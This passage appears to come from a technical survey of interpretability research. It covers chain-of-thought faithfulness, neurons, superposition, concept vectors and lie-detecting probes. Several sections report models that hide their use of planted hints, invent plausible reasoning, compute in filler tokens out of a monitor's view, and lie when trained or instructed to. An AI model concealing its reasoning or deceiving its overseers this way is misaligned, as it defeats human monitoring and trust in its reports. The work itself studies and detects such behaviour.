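In another of their experiments, each prompt contained two questions, and a monitor penalised any reasoning about the second question that appeared in the text for the first. The model responded by writing empty text for the first question and still answered 96.5 per cent of the second questions correctly. Deleting the empty text lowered this to 94.4 per cent, so a removal score would give the text some credit. But replacing it with one random token restored the full accuracy, so the accuracy depended on having some text there, whatever the words were.

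*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a less contrived example from Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The later sentences may be sensible and still play no part in choosing the answer.

### A model trained to hide its use of hints

Missing steps are easier to study when the researcher already knows what the text leaves out. In *Believe it or Not* (2026), Singhal and Kumar created such a case with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They put answer hints into multiple-choice questions and trained the model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same question and favours the better ones. The trained model used the hints without mentioning them and made up plausible reasoning for its answers.

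It answered 98 per cent of questions correctly with hints and 38 per cent without. Its written reasoning never mentioned a hint.

The 60-point gap, found by removing the hints from the prompt, is strong evidence that the hints determined many of the answers. The written reasoning left this out. But Singhal and Kumar knew which part of the prompt to remove. Someone reading only the reasoning would have had no particular reason to try removing the hints, because the text already included an explanation for each answer.

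Singhal and Kumar then looked inside the model using Gemma Scope 2, a set of Google DeepMind tools that includes learned dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 3. They used its cross-layer transcoders, sparse networks that imitate the layers' computation, in versions trained on the original model. They inferred that the retraining had added new computation where these transcoders failed to reconstruct the retrained model's activations.

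The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two latents, in layers 12 and 15, were active on every prompt tested but never in the original model. The pattern of failures was nearly the same whether the hint was right or wrong (correlation 0.971). Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model has a general mechanism for concealment that works regardless of what the hint says.

That goes too far, because the training also changed harmless things, such as answer format, and Singhal and Kumar report that the transcoders could not separate these changes from hint-reading. The signal specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change. If most of the measured change has nothing to do with hints, right and wrong hints will give similar patterns whatever the model does with them. Two latents that are active on every prompt could just as well reflect the new format. The internal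 measurements showed roughly where training had changed the model, but they didn't identify the missing step.

Other internal methods do better when researchers have examples to learn from. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) on probes, which are small classifiers that read activations. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted hint use as well as a language model that read the entire text, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. This shows that the activations contain information about hint use that the text-reading model missed or could not have found in the text, but it doesn't show how the model being studied uses that information.

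### Hint tests on ordinary models

Singhal and Kumar trained their model to be silent, so their result shows that this behavior is possible but not how common it is. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues had already tested models without such training by planting biasing patterns in the worked examples before a question. The models wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention the patterns, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026).

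Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) extended this to models trained to reason at length before they answer, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reuses the design with its own wording. In one version a Stanford professor believes the wrong answer, in another the prompt's metadata contains it, and in another it comes from unauthorised access to an answer key. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models in Anthropic's study disclosed their use of the hint in well under 20 per cent of cases. Reinforcement learning based on correct outcomes increased disclosure at first, but the gains soon levelled off. Brauer and colleagues add that disclosure rates were much higher in some settings, so a single percentage is a poor summary.

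In the most recent detailed comparison, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each model, they chose 60 difficult science questions that it could normally answer and planted a wrong answer in metadata beside each question. They counted how often the model switched to the planted answer without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose that answer when it wasn't planted.

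All eleven models followed the hint more often than chance. The excess rate of following the hint without acknowledging it ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but was in the middle for concealment, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most but was only moderately likely to follow a hint.

Deciding what counts as disclosure is hard because a sentence can mention the source of an answer without crediting it. Dhoot and colleagues had another language model judge whether the reasoning referred to the planted answer or relied on it. They also tested OLMo-3 at several stages of training, on a different set of questions. For the final version, the metadata appeared by name in 76 per cent of the answers judged to conceal the hint. In some of these answers, the model discussed another metadata field, a supposed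 success rate of 73 per cent, and then presented the planted answer as its own conclusion.

An earlier stage of OLMo-3, trained by imitating example responses, disclosed its use of hints more often. It often worked out the right answer, identified the conflict with the metadata, and wrote that it would follow the metadata. The next stage, which trained the model on preferences between responses, made it less likely to follow hints but also less likely to disclose it when it did. These results come from one family of models, so preference training may not have the same effect in others.

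Outside tests like these matter because the developers' own reports are incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but differ in how they measure faithfulness and present the results. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in research papers but doesn't systematically include such tests in its safety framework reports.

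### Computation behind meaningless tokens

A model can also compute while writing or reading text that has no meaning. Researchers test this by placing filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between a question and its answer. The filler is the same for every question, so its wording can't contain the reasoning. But the network still computes activations at each filler position and can use them at later positions.

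In 2023, replacing written reasoning with dots gave no benefit, but by December 2025 filler tokens could help. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition maths questions without written reasoning. Adding filler tokens raised its accuracy from 45 to 51 per cent.

Baherwani and colleagues tested thirteen models with counting numbers as filler. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on four-digit multiplication. Several other models gained little or nothing. Some of the benefit may not come from working on the question. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, the gain persisted even when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the question.

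They gave Opus 4.5 a second task that left no trace in its text. The model had to multiply two numbers but output "N/A" whenever the correct product was odd. Filler raised its success on those cases from 33.5 to 44.5 per cent without lowering its accuracy on the other multiplications. The instruction was open and harmless, so the result shows a capability, not an attempt to evade a monitor.

Brauer and colleagues recovered some of the hidden steps. They asked the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as what the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon add up to. They then applied the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which tokens ranked highest. In DeepSeek V3, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the late layers just before the answer. When the model got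 the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

To check that the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues transplanted the stored information at the dots from one question to another. Both questions asked for a remembered fact plus the same number, but the facts differed. The transplant raised the first question's answer from about 96th to about 11th place among the model's candidates, and made it the output 13 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the dot positions carry part of the computation, though the number was held only in the activations at those positions and not in the text of the dots.

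The researchers used another language model to interpret the logit-lens output and identified the hidden values in 82 to 94 per cent of cases. But they had picked tasks whose steps are single numbers or names, and they warn that a goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to find this way.

One comparison supports reading written reasoning literally, at least for easy cases. When DeepSeek V3 solved a system of equations in writing, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down, so the written steps seem to match the computation quite well on this task.

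### Whether hard tasks force reasoning into text

The main reply to all these examples is that they involve steps a model can do without writing them down. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025, in a paper that Dhoot and colleagues set out to replicate. A model does a limited amount of computation before each token. If a task needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text then contains part of the computation, which someone monitoring the text could find.

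Dhoot and colleagues tested this with hints that the model had to work out. For instance, a hint might point to the answer numbered (X + D) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder after dividing by 4 is 2, and the answer is C. For most models, unacknowledged use of such hints fell close to the no-hint baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them but almost always showed the calculation. GPT-5.5's excess unacknowledged use fell from 38 percentage points to 5.

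This is encouraging, but the two figures for GPT-5.5 measure slightly different things. For simple hints, the judge checked whether the reasoning referred to or relied on the planted answer. For complex hints, it checked whether the calculation appeared in the text, so a model could pass by showing the calculation without stating that it chose its answer because of it. The experiment also can't show whether models ignored a hint because they couldn't decode it without writing out the steps, or because having to write them out made the models less likely to use it.

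Other work suggests the same. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether errors inserted into the reasoning affect what follows, and argues that the text's causal role depends on task difficulty. A study reviewed in *One Faithful Pass* found that answers depended more on the written steps when problems needed more computation and when the model was trained for reasoning. Larger models without that training tended not to rely on their written steps.

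So the argument is strongest for long tasks, but how long a task must be depends on the model. Baherwani and colleagues found that, with written reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved 99.8 per cent of their nested arithmetic problems and Qwen3-235B solved 11 per cent. GPT-5.5's figure is less certain because they couldn't fully control how it produced its answers. Dhoot and colleagues found that most of their models needed written steps for multi-digit multiplication, while Claude Opus 4.8 barely did. One model may therefore be able to skip steps that another has to write down, and better models will probably be able to skip more.

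Models also often wrote out their steps when they didn't need to. In every combination of model and complex hint that Dhoot and colleagues tried, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30 per cent, even when the model could decode the hint silently. They suspect that current training encourages this openness. If so, much of what makes these models easy to monitor is a habit, and training that rewards a model for evading a monitor could remove it.

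Even on a long task, the argument applies only to the parts that are hard to compute. An agent might need pages of text to carry out a plan but choose to pursue it in a single step, without writing anything down. Copying a planted answer takes very little computation, as the Gemma model showed, and realizing that a grader will check only the final answer may take just as little.

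## Neurons as detectors

A step that a model leaves out of its written reasoning still has to happen somewhere in the network. Neurons are the obvious parts to examine because the network is already divided into them. Mueller and colleagues point out that testing neurons one by one also doesn't require a theory of how the model does the task.

### Why neurons looked like natural units

There is also a mathematical reason to expect individual neurons to mean something, at least in some layers. Suppose one layer turns its input x into a list h = Wx, and the next layer computes Uh. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W with MW and U with UM⁻¹ changes the numbers in h but not the output, because

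UM⁻¹MWx = UWx.

The individual numbers in h are then arbitrary coordinates, so there is no reason to expect any one of them to have a meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a transformer's residual stream as an example. The hidden list of an MLP is different because each number passes separately through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Mixing the numbers beforehand would change the result, so these coordinates are not arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis and usually reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind.

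Some neurons in image models behave like detectors. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. In a network that generates images, researchers found neurons responsible for drawing trees or windows, and confirmed this by switching them off or on.

Treating neurons in general as detectors assumes that each neuron detects only one thing and that everything the model distinguishes has its own neuron. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

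### Labelling a neuron from its strongest examples

To label a neuron, a researcher usually runs the model on a large collection of texts or images, sorts them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and looks at the top ten or twenty. Whatever these have in common becomes the label. Programs now do much of this work. For the labels that Arora and colleagues used for Llama's neurons, one language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron, and a second model predicted the neuron's activations from each description. The description that gave the most accurate predictions became the label.

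A clear pattern in the top examples can still be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and found that the top examples for neuron 221 suggested a clear but different label in each of three collections of text. The Quora questions that most activated the neuron asked about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

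Neuron 221 wasn't unusual in showing different patterns in different collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues drew on 624,712 sentences from four collections and gave annotators sets of ten sentences, without saying which sets were a neuron's top examples and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' sets, compared with 14 per cent of the random ones. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

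Annotators found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, so these did just as well as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one collection have little in common with the furthest in another. Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, who differed a lot in how readily they found one.

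This is weaker evidence against neurons than it may seem. The study's "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final-layer output at one special token. These don't each pass through a nonlinearity, so there was little reason to expect them to beat random directions. The warning about labels still applies to any kind of unit. Some coordinates did have a stable meaning. In 1.9 per cent of the word-coordinate pairs tested, far more than expected by chance, the word became steadily more or less common along the coordinate in all four collections. But the words with the most such pairs were words like "can" and "is", and a person reading ten sentences is unlikely to notice a change in their frequency.

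### Five features in two neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Five features can share two neurons if each feature has a direction of length 1 and the directions are 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon:

| Feature | Angle | First neuron | Second neuron |
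|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

If the first neuron's value is 0.31, the input may contain feature 2, feature 5, or feature 1 at about a third of its full strength, so the value doesn't identify the feature. The inputs that activate the neuron most strongly would still look consistent, because they would all contain feature 1. In a dataset without feature 1, the strongest examples would contain features 2 and 5, and the same neuron would get a different label.

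The two neurons together carry more information than either does alone. To check for a feature, a later layer can take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. When only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the five dot products are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the effect of the overlap, leaving 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others. Larger weights can bring the 0.69 back up to 1.

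This fails when features 2 and 5 occur together. Their values on the second neuron cancel, so the activation is (0.62, 0), the same as feature 1 would produce at strength 0.62. The later layer then wrongly detects feature 1 and misses features 2 and 5.

Superposition can therefore work when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, so few occur together. If the five features occur independently and each is present in half of all inputs, 84 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. This share falls to 20 per cent if each feature is present in a tenth of inputs.

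Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained small networks to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, because it can't filter out the overlap between them.

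They also trained networks with ten features and five hidden neurons, each with its own ReLU. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron had a single meaning. When each was present 5 to 8 per cent of the time, every neuron was polysemantic, and at frequencies in between, the networks had both kinds. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) argues mathematically that the number of neurons has a similar effect, and that too few neurons lead to codes that spread concepts across many of them.

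Real networks also seem to contain both kinds of neuron, which is consistent with the toy results. But the researchers chose the toy networks' features and how often each occurred. Nobody has a list of a language model's features and their frequencies, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise.

### Neurons and latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

If features are overlapping directions, the natural response is to stop reading neurons and use an SAE to look for the directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) compared SAE latents with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The SAE had about a million latents and was trained on the residual stream halfway through the model.

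*Scaling Monosemanticity* first checked whether the latents of its sparse autoencoder merely duplicated individual neurons. For a random sample of latents, it computed the correlation between each latent's activations and those of every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the latents, even the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

They then inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random latents by hand. The neurons were much harder to interpret and typically activated in several unrelated contexts. For 100 of each, another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of the unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on held-out text. The latents scored significantly higher on average. In a separate test, Opus rated how well the text that activated a unit fitted the unit's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The latents again scored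 higher than the neurons, which in this test came from the layer just before.

The comparison is good evidence that a typical latent in that dictionary was easier to describe than a typical neuron in that model. But SAE training rewards latents for being active on few inputs, which probably makes them easier to describe whether or not they match the model's own features. The comparison also didn't test which kind of unit influences the model's answers more.

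### The best current case for neurons

Later work suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier circuit studies wrongly treated the MLP's outputs as its neurons, although those outputs have no privileged basis, and used a noisy attribution method. With the MLP's hidden activations and a better attribution method, circuits made of neurons were as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE latents on subject-verb agreement. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron in Llama could also switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions like the one about Dallas.

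In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoders trained to imitate individual MLPs. They treated a neuron's positive and negative values as separate units and kept only the strongest few dozen on each token. In an automated test of how distinguishable a unit's activating examples are, the top activations of neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as those of transcoder latents. The scores dropped noticeably when the examples came from the neurons' full range of activations. A neuron may therefore be a fairly clean detector when strongly active but a poor one otherwise.

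The weaker activations may not matter much to the output. When Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLPs with only their strongest neurons and a small trained correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than when transcoders replaced the MLPs. The transcoders reconstructed the MLPs' outputs more accurately, so some of what they learn seems to have little effect on what the model does.

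Many transcoder latents were also near-copies of single neurons. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for over half of all latent activations, though they were much rarer in early layers. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the latents that reappeared were copies. These results are not directly comparable with the 82 per cent figure for Claude 3 Sonnet, which seems to show the opposite, because that SAE read the residual stream, which mixes the contributions of many layers, while each of these transcoders imitates one MLP.

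Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, are less favourable to neurons. They score a set of units on whether it can rebuild the model's activations, and on whether each activation has only one possible breakdown into a few units. A breakdown into at most K units is guaranteed to be unique if the largest overlap between any two directions is less than

1/(2K − 1).

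The largest overlap in the pentagon, ignoring signs, is 0.81. This is below the limit of 1 for K = 1 but above the limit of 1/3 for K = 2, so the guarantee no longer holds when two features are present. For example, features 2 and 5 together look like feature 1.

Neurons rebuild the activations perfectly because they are part of the network, but they scored only 0.5 per cent on a measure based on this condition. SAE latents scored 68.2 per cent but captured only 48.8 per cent of the variance. The neurons' score is probably low partly because many neurons are active at once, which makes the limit tiny. Keeping only the few dozen strongest neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did, should help.

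Some concepts still don't seem to have a neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The example that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the right phrase 75.6 per cent of the time, while for neurons this almost never happened. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons but none specific to red. The transcoder had latents specific to red, each combining two to four neurons.

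### Groups of neurons that work together

Results like the one for "red" suggest using groups of neurons as the unit. Trying every group is impossible, because n neurons form 2ⁿ of them. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look instead for neurons that tend to be active together. They record an MLP's hidden activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token of a large text, and then find two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

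A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z defines a group by its weights on neurons, and the method sets all but the largest weights to zero. Each column of Y lists how much of every group is present at one token. These amounts can't be negative, which encourages the method to find parts that combine by addition. Each row of Y shows which tokens a group responds to, so the researchers can use those tokens to label the group.

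To test whether the groups affect the model's output, Shafran and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B the opening "I think that" and amplified one group at a time, at seven strengths in both directions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how fluent the continuations were and how well they expressed the group's concept, and the researchers counted only the best result. The groups beat SAE latents at every layer tested. They also often matched or beat directions computed from sentences written to express the concept, although those directions had the advantage of labelled examples.

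The comparison has some weaknesses. Shafran and colleagues used 100 groups per layer, but drew the latents at random from public SAEs with far larger dictionaries, and broad concepts may be easier to steer towards than narrow ones. They partly addressed this by training SAEs with only 100 latents on the same data, which also did worse than the groups. In later layers, the concept labels came from the words that each unit makes more likely, so it isn't surprising that amplifying the unit produced related text. That applies to SAE latents as well, so it doesn't explain why the groups did better. The ratings seem reasonable, since their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.8 on a sample of 50.

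The days of the week are the clearest example of how neurons share work. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, the groups of neurons for the seven days shared a core, and each group also had some neurons that the others lacked. Amplifying the core raised the logits (the model's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities) of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in Sunday's group raised the logit for "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six.

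The split was less clean for some other days. Tuesday's own neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5, and Thursday's also raised "Wednesday" slightly. Still, a label for any one of these neurons would miss most of this structure, because whether the model favours "Sunday" or days of the week in general depends on which neurons are active together.

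## Concept vectors for ideas the analyst names

Researchers identify groups of neurons from the network's own activity and label them afterwards. An analyst who already has a concept in mind, such as stripes or truth, can instead collect examples of it and compute a direction, called a concept vector, from the activations those examples produce.

### Two ways to compute a vector and one way to score it

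Suppose the concept is stripes. The analyst gathers photographs with and without stripes, runs them through an image classifier, and records each photograph's activation a at one layer.

One option is to train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. Logistic regression, a common choice, looks for a direction v and a number b such that

σ(v · a + b)

is close to 1 for striped photographs and close to 0 for the rest, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The simpler option is to subtract the average activation without the concept, μ₋, from the average with it, μ₊:

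v = μ₊ − μ₋.

These two vectors can differ even on clean data. For example, in an activation with two numbers, a true statement might contribute (1, 0) and a false one (−1, 0). Sentence length, which is unrelated to truth, might contribute s·(1, 1), where s varies widely. The difference of averages is then (2, 0), which points exactly along truth. A classifier does better with (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels s. But (1, −1) is worse for steering, because it equals 2·(1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to an activation changes length as well as truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023) use a similar example in *The Geometry of Truth* to argue for differences of averages.

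Having a vector doesn't show that the model responds to the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a test called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which starts from a classifier's vector. If h(a) is the network's score for "zebra", its sensitivity to stripes on one image is the derivative of h along v:

S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v.

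The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a small push towards stripes would raise the zebra score on 90 per cent of those images.

Even a random set of photographs yields a vector, so the method needs a control. Kim and colleagues recompute the vector, typically 500 times, against different random images and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, a "dotted" vector scored high for zebras at one layer but failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, stripes were always the most important concept for zebras.

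These methods assume that the model has the analyst's concept, that the two sets of examples differ only in that concept, and that a single direction captures it. They often also assume that the model uses the concept if an analyst can read it from the activations.

### When the deciding concept scores 0.5

TCAV can miss a concept completely. Suppose a classifier flags badly exposed photographs, and c = v · a is an image's brightness relative to normal. Very dark and very bright photographs are equally bad, so the class score is c². With v of length 1, the derivative along v is 2c:

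| Brightness c | Class score c² | Derivative 2c | Score after ablating brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The derivative is positive on two of the four images, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which Kim and colleagues treat as no relation, but only brightness affects the output. A random vector that overlaps brightness at all also scores 0.5, so the control doesn't distinguish the brightness vector from a random one. Averaging the derivatives instead of counting signs doesn't help, since they sum to zero, but ablation does reveal the dependence.

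TCAV can also produce the opposite error, because it ignores the size of an effect. A concept that adds a thousandth of a point to every image's score gets a perfect TCAV score of 1.0. *Best of both worlds* (2021) explains that TCAV counts the signs of derivatives because their scale isn't known in advance, and that even a large derivative doesn't measure how much a direction contributed to a decision.

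### What else the examples have in common

A vector's label names the concept the analyst used to choose the examples, but the vector may also reflect other properties those examples share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, presumably because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits.

Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, measured the effect on TCAV using artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes. One class was "striped triangles" of any colour. When colour and shape were independent in the training images, only the stripes and triangle vectors scored high across several layers. When every red shape was a triangle, the red vector scored high too. Schut thinks the network is unlikely to rely on red, because it recognised about 95 per cent of striped triangles. But the network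 could still have used red as evidence of a triangle when it was present. TCAV can't distinguish a network that uses red from one whose red vector merely overlaps its triangle vector.

Analysts can partly correct this through their choice of contrast examples. Adding red shapes without stripes to the negative set for stripes penalises a vector that responds to red, but the analyst has to think of red first. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of negative examples substantially changed what a vector meant in a skin-cancer classifier. A vector can also depend on where the concept appears, so examples with stripes on the left yield a vector for "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues also recommend checking several layers, because vectors for the same concept can affect the output differently at different layers.

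### Truth as a direction

Truth is a harder concept than stripes, and a direction for it would be useful because it might reveal when a model outputs statements it represents as false. Marks and Tegmark looked for one in Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They read the activation at the end of each sentence, after finding that swapping activations there changed whether the model then labeled the statement "TRUE" or "FALSE".

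True and false statements separated cleanly within each set, but the direction that separated them sometimes differed between sets. In some layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. For statements comparing two numbers, the direction for "larger than" was opposite to the direction for "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of comparison shared a direction, so larger models may represent truth in a more general way.

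Marks and Tegmark suggest that some of these directions partly track "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated, whether the statement is "Beijing is in China", which is true, or "Beijing is not in China", which is false. Computing the vector from both kinds of statement helps, because association then predicts the wrong truth value for half the examples.

A vector computed this way also changed the model's answers. Adding it to false statements moved the model 85 per cent of the way to the confidence in "TRUE" that it had for true ones. Subtracting it from true statements moved the model 97 per cent of the way to its confidence for false ones. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for such experiments, repeated the test and got 88 and 98 per cent. This is strong evidence that the direction matters when a model has to label simple statements, but it doesn't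 show much about how a model behaves when it has a reason to lie.

### Instructions to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (July 2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B whether statements were true, after telling them to answer honestly, telling them to lie, or giving a neutral instruction. The instruction to lie cut Llama's accuracy on plain statements from 97 to 10 per cent, though Llama obeyed it less consistently on negated ones.

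Linear probes could predict the instructed answer under all three instructions. Long and colleagues also used SAE latents to compare the average activations under each instruction. In Llama, the deceptive averages moved sharply away from the truthful ones between layers 10 and 16. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Some of the shift may reflect the wording of the prompts, since only the deceptive one contained words like "dishonest" and "incorrectly".

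Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the facts and reverses its answer in later layers. They may be right, but their probes can't show this, and they did no causal tests. They trained separate probes for each instruction, and under the deceptive one the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Reversing the sign of a probe for the truth therefore gives a probe for the instructed answer, so a probe's success isn't evidence of which one the activations contain.

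Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolated this problem in a simple game. The prompt gives the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for that value. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it lied to rivals on every test. He measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a fully reversed ranking.

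A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. It would be natural to conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. With allies, the true value and the required answer are identical, so the training labels can't determine which one the probe should learn. With rivals they are opposites, and the two AUROCs must sum to 1:

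AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1.

The score of 0.006 for truth is therefore a score of 0.994 for the required answer.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so separating the two labels may not account for all the improvement. The prompt also states the flag's value, so the probe may be detecting a copy of that text. Still, a score far below chance doesn't show that a model has stopped representing the truth. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which the average score on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after further reinforcement learning, although that training never targeted the probe. The same explanation might apply there, but he didn't test it.

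### Transfer from one kind of lie to another

Probes often transfer well across topics. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a template, so the probe may have learned to detect the template rather than dishonesty.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a more varied set on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred well among five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They mostly failed (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model gave up its original answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie.

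A probe trained on every type together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones, and that training on a single type often misses the general ones. This seems right for the types they tested, but the joint probe had seen labelled examples of each. They also found that one measure of similarity between two probes' directions predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The measure gives more weight to dimensions along which the activations vary a lot. It requires a probe already trained on the new kind of lie, so researchers can't use it for kinds they haven't thought of.

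Transfer can be much worse than chance. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained a logistic probe on plain fabrications and tested it on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 3.1. These are the AUROCs about two-thirds of the way through the model:

| What the model lies about | Probe trained on fabrications | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
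| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question, in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probes in the last column read the activations after a follow-up question about deception, so the columns differ in more than training data. Still, the information was there in every case, and the fabrication probe mostly failed to find it. Moustafa and colleagues take the 0.13 to mean that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a fabrication. Given Jayabahu's result, a simpler possibility is that the probe learned some other difference between fabrications and honest answers, and that this difference is reversed when the lie is a denial.

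### Reading, removing and adding

Decoding a concept doesn't show that the model uses it, so researchers also ablate the concept's direction or steer along it. Ablation tests whether the output depends on what the direction normally carries, while steering tests whether the output changes when activation along the direction is stronger than usual. Steering can work even along a direction that hardly varies on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction.

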